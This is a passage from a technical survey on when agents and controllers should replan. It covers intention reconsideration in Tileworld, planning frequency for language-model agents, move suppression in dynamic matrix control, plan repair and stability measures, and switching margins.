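These models penalize only changes in the actions a system executes. They leave out the burden on people who have already prepared for the later steps of a plan.

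## Deciding how often to reconsider a plan

Competitive ratios and regret measure what a system loses by switching plans, but they leave out the time it spends planning. The world keeps changing while a robot or software agent plans, so reconsidering a plan can do harm even if the system keeps it.

Michael Bratman's account of intention starts from the limited time people have to deliberate. He treats an intention as a commitment as well as a wish. Someone who has decided to take the 9:40 train stops comparing it with the bus and starts thinking about how to get to the station. The decision settles one question and narrows the next ones, which helps anyone who can't think about everything at once.

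*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes a design for software agents that limits when they reconsider a plan. A filter discards new options that conflict with the current plan, but an override lets a conflicting option through if a check suggests that it is important. Both the filter and the override must be quick, or the agent will spend its time deciding whether to deliberate.

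An agent that does not always reconsider its plan will sometimes miss a better option. This policy can still be right if finding better options would take more time than they save.

*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) sets out the control loop of an agent built this way. The agent observes the world, updates its beliefs and runs a quick check on whether to reconsider. If it decides to reconsider, it generates options, chooses among them and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. Then it executes one action and starts again. Ideally, the agent would reconsider only when deliberation would change what it intends to do.

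### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured the value of commitment. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. The agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. They could vary how long the agent took to make a plan and how fast the world changed.

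One experiment compared a cautious agent that replanned after every step, an agent that replanned after every four steps, and a bold agent that finished each plan before making another. The bold agent did best when planning was slow or the world changed little, but the cautious agent matched it when planning took little time and the world changed fast.

A rough calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose that making a plan takes $c$ seconds and the agent replans every $T$ seconds. Changes that call for a new plan arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per second, and each one wastes a fraction $\ell$ of the agent's time until the agent notices it. On average a change goes unnoticed for $T/2$ seconds, so the time lost per second is about

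$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{\lambda\ell T}{2},$$

which is smallest at

$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda\ell}}.$$

If planning takes 3 seconds, a change arrives every 100 seconds, and each change wastes all of the agent's time until the agent replans, the best interval is about 24 seconds. If planning takes 0.03 seconds, the best interval is about 2.4 seconds. The formula is reliable only when $T^*$ is much longer than $c$.

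Kinny and Georgeff then let the bold agent also replan whenever its target vanished, and it did best in every setting. The calculation suggests this worked because a vanished target is the most harmful kind of change, yet the agent can notice it without planning. Every further step towards a vanished target is wasted. If a simple check catches nine out of ten harmful changes immediately, only the remaining tenth have to wait for the next scheduled reconsideration, and the best interval in the first example rises from 24 to 77 seconds.

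In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (1994), Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel, build stockpiles and choose tiles of the right shape. The experiment covered 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed at every rate of change, but the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate.

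Commitment helped most when the world changed at a moderate rate. In a slow world, few new options arise and the agent has time to consider them all. As the world speeds up, unnecessary deliberation does more harm. But in a very fast world, the agent completes so few tasks that each missed opportunity matters more, which offsets part of the gain from commitment. Pollack also found that beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no further improvement.

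Schut and Wooldridge's results were less favourable to boldness than Pollack's. Their bold agent never replanned in the middle of a plan, even if its target had disappeared. When planning took no time, the cautious agent did better than the bold one once the world changed fast enough. Pollack's agents had to spend time on reasoning and could override their commitments, which probably explains much of the difference.

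Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent, which decided while running whether to reconsider. They adapted a principle from Russell and Wefald, who treat deliberation as one more action: an agent should deliberate only if the expected improvement exceeds the value of the time it takes. In Tileworld, this became a simple rule. The agent keeps its plan as long as

$$\text{distance to target}<\frac{\text{average distance to a cell}}{\text{expected number of new holes}},$$

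where the new holes are those likely to have appeared since it last deliberated. The right-hand side is a rough guess at how far away the nearest new hole is. Suppose that the target is 4 cells away and the average distance is 10. With two new holes the guess is 5 cells, so the agent carries on. With three it is 3.3, so the agent reconsiders.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When making a plan took four time steps, the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold agent but moved much less. However, the experimenters told the adaptive agent how often holes appear, which a real agent would have to learn. Its rule also leaves out the time spent planning, although the theory behind the rule subtracts that time. This may be why the agent reconsidered more readily when planning was slower. Schut and Wooldridge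 instead suggest that it did so because more holes appear and vanish during a longer planning period.

### How often language-model agents should plan

Paglieri and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents built from language models. They define the planning advantage as the expected improvement in future reward from replacing the current plan with a new one. An agent should plan when this exceeds

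$$C_{\text{plan}}=C_{\text{tokens}}+C_{\text{latency}}+C_{\text{noise}}.$$

The first term is the computation required, which grows with the length of the plan in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The second is the loss from delay while the model writes, and the third is the harm from unstable plans.

Their main tests used Llama-3.3-70B without extra training. At each step the model received a description of its surroundings, a short history and its current plan, and replied with one action. On planning steps it first wrote a new plan, which replaced the old one. The table shows the results for Crafter, the survival game.

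| When the agent planned | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step took more than three times as many tokens as planning every fourth step and lost most of the benefit. Neither delay nor token use can explain the loss, because the game waits for the agent to move and the score didn't penalize token use. So the main argument for boldness in Tileworld did not apply here. Delay would be an additional problem for a robot that has to act in real time.

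Paglieri and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to instability. Their evidence is backtracking in the graph-search task, where they counted how often an agent returned to the node it had occupied two steps earlier. But they suggest that long deliberation and long histories may also distract the model from what matters, and the backtracking count can't separate distraction from instability. The frozen-snapshot test would show how much the plans vary by chance.

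The best frequency also depended on the model. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the graph task with no plan, or with a single plan at the start, than with more frequent planning, perhaps because the task was easy enough to solve without planning. In Crafter, Gemini did badly when it planned at every step, partly because of a formatting fault in which it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it uses for its own reasoning.

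Paglieri and colleagues tried to avoid setting a planning frequency by telling models to plan only when necessary, but the models tended to plan either always or never. Training worked better. They first trained the 8B model to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at various intervals, then used reinforcement learning to reward good play. The resulting agent, which chose when to plan, scored 0.387 with 1,714 tokens. This was slightly above the larger model's best score and took 85% fewer tokens. A copy that went through both stages without plans scored 0.298.

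The imitation stage was essential. Without it, the agent that could choose when to plan scored 0.210, below the 0.274 of an agent trained to act without plans. Even the successful agent's timing was imperfect. As rated by another language model, it completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and abandoned another 41% for a good reason. The remaining plans, about 39%, fit neither description.

### Why PilotRL found the opposite

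*PilotRL* reports a steady benefit from frequent updates. The researchers tested a trained Llama 3.1 8B on BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent follows instructions on a small grid.

| Plan updated | Success | Average steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every step | 68.24% | 15.8 |
| Every two steps | 62.57% | 18.2 |
| Every five steps | 53.28% | 24.5 |

Training could account for much of this. The model learned to work with a plan that changes after every action, so the longer intervals were unfamiliar to it. Paglieri and colleagues' comparison of fixed intervals used models that had not been trained on any of those intervals. Training also improved the quality of the plans, which should reduce $C_{\text{noise}}$.

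The two systems also replan differently. In *PilotRL*, the model keeps the steps it has already executed and edits the remaining ones where necessary. Paglieri and colleagues show the model its previous plan but ask it for a plan to complete the task, which leaves more room for a change of direction. Making small corrections at every step may be harmless even when starting over each time would do harm.

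The tasks and plans differ too. A plan in *PilotRL* recommends an action for each step, so one unexpected event can make the remaining actions unsuitable. The plans in Crafter are more general, such as finding food before making better tools, so they stay useful longer. A BabyAI task also takes only 16 to 25 steps, so an agent that updates its plan every five steps has only a few chances to correct a mistake.

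Neither paper separates these explanations. Researchers could do so by training copies of one model at different planning intervals and testing every copy at all of them, once editing the plan and once rewriting it completely. Until then, *PilotRL*'s result is good evidence for updating the plan at every step in a system trained to do so, on short tasks with detailed plans. It provides little evidence about models without that training on long tasks.

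### Replanning when something contradicts the plan

An agent that uses event-triggered replanning makes a new plan when it sees signs that the current plan's assumptions have failed, instead of waiting for a fixed interval to pass. The bold agent did this when its target vanished.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (August 2026) tests such a trigger in a two-player cooking game. The agent has to choose a job that complements its partner's, but it sees only the partner's movements, so it keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing. If the most likely job is chopping, the agent calculates how probable the partner's recent movements would be for someone chopping, and treats a probability below a set threshold as a contradiction.

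One odd movement may mean nothing, so the agent interrupts its work only if its estimate of the partner's job had been stable and confident, it is in the middle of a job itself, and enough time has passed since the last interruption. It also checks whether the movement contradicts its estimate before updating that estimate. Otherwise, the new estimate might already explain the movement, and the agent would miss the change.

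The researchers compared this trigger with three others in nine settings, which combined three kitchen layouts with three groups of partners. The table gives averages over all nine settings.

| What triggers a replan | Reward | Replans per episode |
|---|---:|---:|
| The partner contradicts the estimate | 526 | 3 |
| Ten steps have passed | 529 | 60 |
| The partner finishes a job or holds a relevant item | 502 | 74 |
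| A second language model recommends it | 533 | 93 |

The rewards varied too widely between runs to rank the triggers. The second language model triggered the most replans, which fits Paglieri and colleagues' finding that models are poor at deciding when to plan unless trained to do it.

The contradiction trigger responds only to the partner's behavior, so it can miss other reasons to replan. In one setting, replanning every ten steps earned 515 points and the contradiction trigger earned 337, possibly because the agent could improve its plan even when the partner had done nothing surprising. In the layout that requires the closest cooperation, every trigger earned fewer than 20 points, because better timing doesn't help when the planner can't do the task.

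Informing the agent about a change was not enough to make it respond. In the open kitchen, a rival agent without the trigger identified its partner's job correctly 78% of the time, compared with 79% for the agent with the trigger. But when its estimate was right, the rival still chose or continued an unsuitable job at 41% of decision points, compared with 20% for the agent with the trigger. With one group of partners, an agent that used the estimate only to trigger interruptions earned 1,405, while one that only read the estimate in its prompt earned 1,190. This suggests that designers should build the trigger into the control program rather than rely on the model to detect that its plan is out of date.

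### Putting a budget on replanning

A trigger can fire too often, especially when each replan is slow. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) studies robots whose planners read a growing record of observations, failures and messages. In a navigation task with one agent, a replan took 2.3 seconds. With eight agents, the planner read almost 14 times as much text and a replan took 29.7 seconds. Kinny and Georgeff set the planning delay by hand, but in these robots it grows as histories get longer and more agents join.

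Their controller, BRACE, allows a replan at step $t$ only if

$$\text{a trigger has fired},\qquad \Delta_t\ge\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa_t\ge\omega.$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the number of steps since the planner last ran, and $\kappa_t$ is the number since the plan last changed. The cooldown $\delta$ limits how often the planner runs, while the commitment window $\omega$ gives a new plan time to work. Repeated failures can override both. If the controller allows a replan, it also limits how much text the planner may read and sets a deadline for the answer.

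Success rates alone can hide the need for such limits. In one simulated navigation test, robots without a budget completed every task, but 85.5% of their replans missed a 2.5-second deadline. That share fell to 4.7% with BRACE and a program that shortened the planner's input. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for a real robot arm on two tasks.

| Task | Method | Success | Replans per episode | Missed deadlines |
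|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Picking fruit | One plan, never revised | 8% | 0 | – |
| Picking fruit | Replanning without a budget | 24% | 3.4 | 42.7% |
| Picking fruit | Replanning with a budget | 40% | 1.9 | 18.6% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | One plan, never revised | 0% | 0 | – |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Replanning without a budget | 12% | 3.8 | 61.3% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Replanning with a budget | 32% | 2.2 | 27.5% |

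The budgeted robot replanned less and succeeded more often, but it also had the program that shortened the planner's input. That program alone accounted for most of the reduction in missed deadlines in one of the simulations. These results support the replanning budget as a whole but don't show how much the cooldown and the commitment window contributed.

In another of their simulations, robots that never replanned reached their destination in 53.3% of episodes, the same share as robots that replanned 4.5 times per episode.

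### Do the results apply to newer models?

The newest agent model in these studies is GPT-5.2, which *Bayesian Partner Modelling* tested alongside the older GPT-4o. Across the nine settings, the agent with the contradiction trigger earned an average of 526 with GPT-4o and 528 with GPT-5.2, while the rival without it earned 269 and 256. The advantage therefore held with both models, at least in this game. But the comparison of different triggers used only GPT-4o, and the tests of planning frequency used Llama models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

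The specific intervals are unlikely to carry over to the frontier models of late 2026. A better planner does less harm when it replans often, which favours shorter intervals, but its plans also stay useful for longer, so it has less need to replan. Either effect could be larger. The results for *PilotRL* fit the first effect, and those for Gemini on the graph task fit the second.

Newer models that reason at length before each action may in effect replan at every step, even if their instructions tell them to follow an existing plan. Counting the written plans would miss these changes, so an engineer who wants such a model to commit would have to check its actions against the plan. Paglieri and colleagues turned off Gemini's built-in reasoning for their tests, so they did not measure this effect in Gemini.

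Parts of the older results should hold for stronger models. Even when plans are better, replanning still delays action and uses computing power, and it still helps to notice a failed assumption without making a whole new plan.

### Choosing an interval and a trigger

The following procedure starts with the cheapest remedies and adds others only if tests show a need for them.

1. Measure how long planning takes under realistic conditions, with a full history and all other agents running. Record the slowest 5% of replans as well as the average. If a person has to approve each new plan, include the waiting time.

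2. Test the agent with a single plan that it never revises, with a new plan only when the last one is finished, and with a new plan at every step. If the first does as well as the others, replan only after a failure.

3. Add checks that run at every step without calling the planner. They should establish whether the target still exists, whether the next action is still possible and whether it is safe. A failed safety check should stop the action at once, whatever the replanning rules say.

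4. Try intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps on the same set of tasks. The formula for $T^*$ can suggest where to start. The world must keep running while the agent plans, or the test will favour short intervals. If several intervals do about equally well, choose the longest.

5. List the assumptions on which the plan depends, such as a clear aisle or a partner who is chopping, and add a trigger for each one that the agent can observe. Then use the logs to check whether the triggers are worth having. Suppose that planning takes 3 seconds and a better plan saves 20. If 40% of triggered replans find a better plan, they save 8 seconds on average and are worthwhile. If only 5% of scheduled replans do, they save 1 second and are not.

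6. Look for changes that the triggers miss. At random moments when no trigger has fired, run the planner on a copy of the agent's current information without adopting the result. If it often finds a much better plan, the agent needs another trigger or a shorter interval.

7. Set a cooldown long enough for a new plan to show results. The dispatcher whose robots take two minutes to reach a charging station learns little by reconsidering after ten seconds. Let repeated failures override the cooldown.

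8. Keep a long fixed interval as a fallback for changes that no trigger covers, and repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the task changes.

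## Penalizing changes in model predictive control

Cooldowns and triggers limit when a system may replan. A penalty on change lets it replan at every step, with a larger penalty for larger changes. Process engineers have used such a penalty, called move suppression, for decades. It became standard in dynamic matrix control (DMC), an industrial form of MPC.

The chemical engineer Charles Cutler outlined dynamic matrix control (DMC) in a thesis proposal in 1969. According to *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025), he first tried it in 1973, while locked inside a Shell refinery for three or four months during a strike. Most of the world's larger refineries still use DMC. AIChE's *A Practical Guide to Dynamic Matrix Control* (2025) gives a typical task, which is to raise a unit's feed rate as far as its pressure and steam valves allow. Cutler later described an ammonia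 plant controller that adjusted 41 inputs every ten seconds to manage 160 other variables.

### How dynamic matrix control works

The model in DMC is a list of measured responses. An engineer raises one input by one unit and records how far the output has moved after each interval. Suppose that opening a steam valve by one unit raises a temperature by 0.2 degrees after one interval, 0.35 after two and 0.45 after three. DMC assumes that a move twice as large has twice the effect, and that the effects of successive moves add up. If the controller plans one move now and another an interval later, the dynamic matrix is

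$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0.35&0.2\\0.45&0.35\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column is the response to one move, and the second column starts one row lower because the second move comes later.

Let $e$ be the list of errors that the controller predicts if it leaves the input alone, and $\Delta u$ the list of planned moves. The controller minimizes

$$\|e-A\,\Delta u\|^2+\lambda\|\Delta u\|^2.$$

The first term is the tracking error that remains after the moves. The second is the move suppression penalty, with weight $\lambda$. If no limit on the inputs or outputs gets in the way, the solution is

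$$\Delta u=(A^{T}A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^{T}e,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The controller makes the first move, measures again and repeats the calculation.

The simplest case has one move and one predicted error. If the gain is 0.5 and the error is 1, the formula becomes $\Delta u=0.5/(0.25+\lambda)$. The table also shows what happens if the controller repeats this calculation at every interval and the output responds fully before the next.

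| Weight $\lambda$ | First move | Error left after it | Intervals until the error is below 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 11 |

The moves add up to 2 in every case, so the penalty delays the correction without leaving a permanent error. A penalty on the input itself, instead of on its changes, would leave a permanent error. With a weight of 1, it would hold the input at 0.4 and the error at 0.8. Move suppression also weakens the response to noise. If a sensor reading is off by 0.1, the input moves by 0.2 without a penalty but by only 0.04 with a weight of 1.

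When a plan has two moves, the penalty also changes the plan's shape. The next table uses the steam valve's matrix and a target one degree above the current temperature.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Planned moves | Predicted rise after 1, 2 and 3 intervals |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | +4.95, then −3.54 | 0.99, 1.02, 0.99 |
| 0.1 | +1.95, then +0.40 | 0.39, 0.76, 1.02 |

Without a penalty, the controller opens the valve wide and then closes it most of the way one interval later, to reach the target only two intervals sooner.

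### Nearly redundant inputs

Move suppression also helps when two inputs do almost the same thing. Suppose two valves heat the same tank. Opening both raises the temperature, but opening one and closing the other by the same amount barely changes it. The eigenvalues of $A^{T}A$ measure how strongly the outputs respond to each of these combinations, and here they might be 2 and 0.001.

The controller in effect divides by these eigenvalues to calculate its moves. If noise adds 0.01 to $A^{T}e$ along the first combination, the plan shifts by 0.005. The same noise along the second combination shifts the plan by 10, so the controller swings the valves in opposite directions to correct a tiny error. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to both eigenvalues, which reduces the second shift from 10 to about 0.1 and barely changes the first.

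The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is the condition number, and a matrix with a high one is ill-conditioned. In this example the weight lowers it from 2,000 to about 21:

$$\frac{2+0.1}{0.001+0.1}\approx 21.$$

Short (2016), in *Move Suppression Calculation for Well-Conditioned MPC*, explains why move suppression makes a controller more robust. The condition number limits how much the calculation can magnify relative errors. With a condition number of 2,000, an error of 0.1% in $A^{T}e$ can change the planned moves by up to 200%, but with one of 21 it can change them by only about 2%.

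When a matrix is ill-conditioned, as when two corridors are almost equally good, a little noise can determine which of two very different plans the controller picks.

A controller can become ill-conditioned while it is running. In *Improved Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control*, Harb, Sanborn and colleagues studied a refinery unit with 8 inputs and 13 controlled outputs. The full model had no redundant inputs, but when they removed one output at a time, as might happen after a sensor failure, 4 of the 13 reduced models had redundant inputs. In one of them, the inputs for light and heavy gas oil differed mainly in their effect on the missing output. Without that output, one input had about 1.2 times the effect of the other on each remaining output.

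Harb and colleagues adjust the model instead of adding a penalty. They alter the doubtful gains slightly until the two inputs' effects are exactly proportional, so the controller no longer benefits from moving one input to counter the other. An engineer reviews any gain that would change by more than 20%.

### Choosing the weight

Engineers usually choose the weights by trial and error, first in simulation and then on the plant. This is laborious because each input has its own weight, and changing one weight affects how the controller uses the other inputs. Gous and de Vaal, in *Using MV overshoot as a tuning metric in choosing DMC move suppression*, asked eight engineers to tune the same two simulated controllers, one for a distillation plant and one for a reactor. For one input on the distillation plant, their weights ranged from 0.02 to 100. The engineers with more than five years' experience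 chose more cautious weights for the reactor, but not for the distillation plant.

Gous and de Vaal suggest judging a penalty weight by the input's overshoot, the percentage by which the planned input goes past its final value. Unlike the size of the moves, this percentage doesn't depend on how large the error is. In one of their controllers, overshoot fell from 30.7% at a weight of 1 to 7.0% at 5, 1.3% at 9 and zero at 13. In the steam-valve example, the plan without a penalty overshoots by about 250%.

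They recommend weights that give 20% overshoot where the model is good, and moving towards weights that bring the input to its final value gradually, without overshoot, where it is doubtful. That can require weights far outside the range of 1 to 20 that most engineers are comfortable with. One input on the distillation plant needed a weight of 442. Short points out that the overshoot measure is undefined for processes that don't settle by themselves, such as a tank whose level keeps rising while more flows in than out.

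Moves need more suppression when the model is uncertain, because an unexpectedly strong response can make the controller oscillate. When Gous and de Vaal doubled the reactor's gains without updating the controller's model, aggressive weights tended to produce cycles and the most cautious ones did not. In the one-move example, if the true gain is 1 instead of 0.5, the unpenalized move of 2 changes the error from 1 to −1, the next move reverses it, and the output oscillates forever. With a weight of 0.25, the move of 1 happens to remove the error exactly. With a weight of 1, the first move leaves an error of 0.6, which then shrinks steadily.

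Formulas can replace some of the trial and error. Shridhar and Cooper (1997), in *Selection of the move suppression coefficients in tuning dynamic matrix control*, derived a formula for the weights. They approximated the plant by a simple model with a gain, a time constant and a delay, and aimed to keep the condition number low. Short found that the formula often gives too small a weight, and that the resulting condition number was in some cases about twice the target.

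Short's own formula uses the eigenvalues directly. To reach a condition number $C$, the weight must be

$$\lambda=\max\left(\frac{\mu_{\max}-C\mu_{\min}}{C-1},\,0\right),$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $A^{T}A$. For the two valves and a target of 10, this gives 0.22. Short also derives a simpler upper bound for controllers that update their models while running and have no time to compute eigenvalues.

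The formula also shows a weight can't simply be copied from one plant to another. Doubling every gain in the model quadruples the eigenvalues, so the weight must quadruple too. The engineer still has to choose $C$, which limits the sensitivity to errors but doesn't specify how fast the plant should respond.

### Too much suppression

Gous and de Vaal report that engineers often deal with problems on a new controller by suppressing its moves too heavily. The controller then responds sluggishly and may meet its constraints too late. In the one-move example, suppose a disturbance pushes the output 1 unit above its target, and the upper limit is 0.5 units above the target. The output returns to the limit after one interval with a weight of 0.25, but after four with a weight of 1.

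A strict limit on the output can force the controller to act despite the move penalty, but only if some permitted sequence of moves still satisfies the limit. So that a solution always exists, engineers often replace strict output limits with a penalty for exceeding them, which a heavy move penalty can outweigh. Before increasing the move penalty, an engineer should therefore count how many control cycles pass between the first sign of a disturbance and unacceptable harm.

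If the aim is a smooth output, a penalty on output changes may work better than more move suppression. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues add this penalty to the usual penalties on tracking error and control moves in *Analysis and tuning of a three-term DMC* (2023). They show that it has much the same effect as replacing a fixed target with a gradual approach to it. The time constant of that approach is $\sqrt{s/q}$ intervals, where $s$ is the weight on output changes and $q$ the weight on tracking error. The engineer can therefore set the response time directly. For example, $q=1$ and $s=9$ give a time constant of three intervals. They also prove that the extra term allows better performance and robustness, although their analysis leaves out constraints.

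### Three penalties that are easy to confuse

"Penalizing changes" can mean three different things. In the notation of the first section, where $u_{i|k}$ is the input that the plan made at time $k$ schedules for $i$ steps later, they are:

- **Change from the last applied input**, $\|u_{0|k}-u_{k-1}\|^2$, which protects valves and motors from sudden movements.
- **Steps within the plan**, $\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\|u_{i|k}-u_{i-1|k}\|^2$, which makes each plan smooth.
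- **Departure from the previous plan**, $\sum_{i=0}^{N-2}\|u_{i|k}-u_{i+1|k-1}\|^2$, which keeps the new plan close to the one the system announced a step earlier.

DMC's penalty is the sum of the first two, and it can favour the opposite plan to the one the third favours. Suppose the last input was 0 and the previous plan was to raise it to 2 now and keep it there.

| New plan | Change from last input | Steps within plan | Departure from previous plan |
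|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Move suppression favours leaving the input at 0, although anyone who has prepared for the announced increase would prefer the first plan. It also does little to stop a controller from rewriting the distant part of its plan at every cycle, as long as each version is smooth.

Without the first penalty, a controller penalizes only steps within the plan, so it could choose 1, 1, 1 in one cycle and −1, −1, −1 in the next. Both plans are smooth, but the actuator jumps by 2 when the second replaces the first.

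### Plan stability and plan repair

Many plans consist of separate actions, such as loading a van, so a planner can't measure departure from the old plan by subtracting numbers. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, count the actions that appear in only one of the two plans:

$$D(\pi,\pi')=|\pi\setminus\pi'|+|\pi'\setminus\pi|.$$

Here $\pi$ is the old plan, $\pi'$ is the new one, and $\pi\setminus\pi'$ contains the actions in the old plan that are missing from the new one. Repeated actions count separately.

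Suppose van 1 is due to load, cross a bridge and unload, but the bridge closes. Sending van 1 by the ring road instead replaces one action, so the distance is 2. Sending van 2 by the ring road replaces all three, so the distance is 6. If the vans are equally good, a planner that starts from scratch may choose either, even if van 1's driver is already waiting.

Fox and colleagues compared replanning from scratch with plan repair, which adapts the existing plan to the new situation. Their repair method, built on a planner called LPG, produced plans closer to the original than replanning did, and could also produce them faster.

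Later work confirmed the gain in stability more clearly than the gain in speed. In *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) compared repair with replanning on over 700 problems in three domains. They introduced disturbances partway through execution, whereas Fox and colleagues had changed the situation before it began. Repair kept plans closer to the original with both LPG and their own planner. It was also faster than replanning with their own planner, but with LPG it was clearly faster in only one domain, probably because the problems in the other two were too easy to reveal a difference. In one of those, both methods took at most about 0.05 seconds on average.

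The speed advantage also depends on how much of the old plan is still useful. *Dynamic Repairing A* compares a repair algorithm with a standard search from scratch. Repair was 10% to 80% faster in most cases when the system had executed less than about 40–50% of the plan and the environment had changed slightly or moderately.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, criticize the distance measure for ignoring the order of actions. If the old plan is to open a valve and then start a pump, and the new plan reverses the two, the distance is 0. Their alternative finds the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order, counts the actions left over in both plans, and divides that count by the total number of actions in the two plans. For the valve and pump this gives 2/4, or 0.5. They combine this with a measure of how much the plans' expected final states differ.

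Goldman and colleagues add that the measure scores replacing one truck with another the same as replacing it with a boat. They prefer a measure based on data compression, which counts two plans as similar if a description of both together is not much longer than a description of one.

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) shows that three algorithms for repairing hierarchical plans, which break large tasks into smaller ones, solve three different versions of the problem. The versions differ in part on whether the repaired plan must use every action already executed, a point Goldman and colleagues discuss. If a robot has half filled a box that it no longer needs, one definition requires the repaired plan to use that work, while another lets the robot abandon it.

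Repairing a plan doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change. A planner can find the smallest change by giving each reused action a penalty of 0 and each added or dropped action a penalty of 1, then minimizing the total. But the resulting plan may be slow or expensive, so the planner should usually multiply this total by a weight and add it to the objective it normally minimizes. For example, if sending van 2 instead of van 1 saves 3 minutes but requires four more changes, each of which takes 1 minute of others' time, keeping van 1 is better. Changes to early actions may deserve a higher weight than changes to later ones, as in factory schedules that penalize changes more heavily for jobs about to start.

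### Why a quadratic penalty doesn't prevent a switch

The quadratic penalty for changing an input by 2 is 4 if the change is made in one step, 0.4 if it is spread evenly over ten steps, and 0.04 if it is spread over a hundred. If another setting is even slightly better and stays better, a controller with enough time will therefore gradually move all the way to it.

Gradual change is useful for a valve, which can stop at any position in between. It can be dangerous when the options are distinct. Suppose a robot must pass a pillar 1 metre to its left or 1 metre to its right, and noise reverses its preferred side at every replan. At each step it chooses a sideways position that minimizes the squared distance from the preferred path plus $\lambda$ times the squared sideways move. It therefore covers a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the distance to that path, and its position settles into a swing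 of

$$\pm\frac{1}{1+2\lambda}\text{ metres}$$

around the line through the pillar. Without a penalty it swings 1 metre each way. With a weight of 1 it swings 33 cm each way, and with a weight of 3 only 14 cm. The heavier the penalty, the more smoothly the robot drives into the pillar.

If the penalty is proportional to the size of the move rather than to its square, dividing the move into small steps doesn't reduce the total penalty. Such a penalty can hold an input still when the benefit of moving is small, but as the section on switching costs showed, a controller that looks only one step ahead may then never move. At the pillar, the planner should first choose a side and keep it until the other is better by a set margin. Move suppression can then smooth the steering towards that side.

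## Requiring a margin or a minimum time before switching

A switching margin (hysteresis) or a minimum time between switches (dwell time) can hold the robot to one side of the pillar.

If $\hat c$ is the estimated cost of the current option and $\hat r$ that of the best rival, a planner with a margin $m$ switches only when

$$\hat c-\hat r>m.$$

The thermostat's switching band works in the same way.

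### How large a margin the two-route robot needs

Suppose both corridors lead to the door in exactly 100 seconds. Each new estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the robot replans ten times a second. The gap between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ seconds, so the chance of a change at any one replan is

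$$\Pr\left(Z>\frac{m}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

| Margin (seconds) | Chance of a change per replan | Average time between changes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 | 24% | 0.4 seconds |
| 2 | 7.9% | 1.3 seconds |
| 3 | 1.7% | 5.9 seconds |
| 5 | 0.02% | 8 minutes |

At ten replans a second, a rate of 1.7% means a change every six seconds. If turning round takes 3 seconds, as in the earlier example, the robot would still spend a large part of its time turning. A margin equal to the switching cost is enough only when the estimates are exact, so noisy estimates need a larger margin.

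These rates apply while the robot is near the junction. Every second it drives down one corridor makes that route a second shorter and the other a second longer, because the robot would have to drive back. After 1.5 seconds of steady driving, the chosen route has a real lead of 3 seconds, which protects against switching as well as a 3-second margin does.

A margin makes the robot pass up real improvements smaller than the margin. With exact estimates and a 5-second margin, it would never switch to a route that was 4 seconds faster. If turning round takes 3 seconds, staying loses only 1 second in this case, and never more than 2. Independent noise in the estimates reduces the loss further, because an error of 1 second in the gap between the routes is enough to trigger the switch. That happens at 24% of replans, so the robot changes route within about half a second.

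These figures change if the errors in the two routes' estimates are correlated. An error that affects both routes equally, such as a wrong estimate of the robot's speed, cancels out in the comparison. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a change with a 3-second margin falls from 1.7% to 0.13%. A position error can have the opposite effect, because an estimate that puts the robot too far to the left makes the left route look shorter and the right one longer. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance rises to 4.2%.

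Errors can also persist from one replan to the next. If successive gaps have a correlation of 0.9, a robot without a margin changes route at 14% of replans instead of 50%. A margin then helps even more, because after each switch the gap has to change by at least twice the margin before the robot switches back, and a slowly changing error takes a long time to move it that far. But an error that lasts the whole journey can keep the robot on the wrong route, and the margin makes that route harder to leave.

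When errors are independent, averaging allows a smaller margin. If the robot averages ten estimates and compares the routes once a second, with a 1-second margin it switches routes at 1.3% of comparisons, or about once every 80 seconds. However, it detects real changes up to a second later.

### Choosing among a bank of controllers

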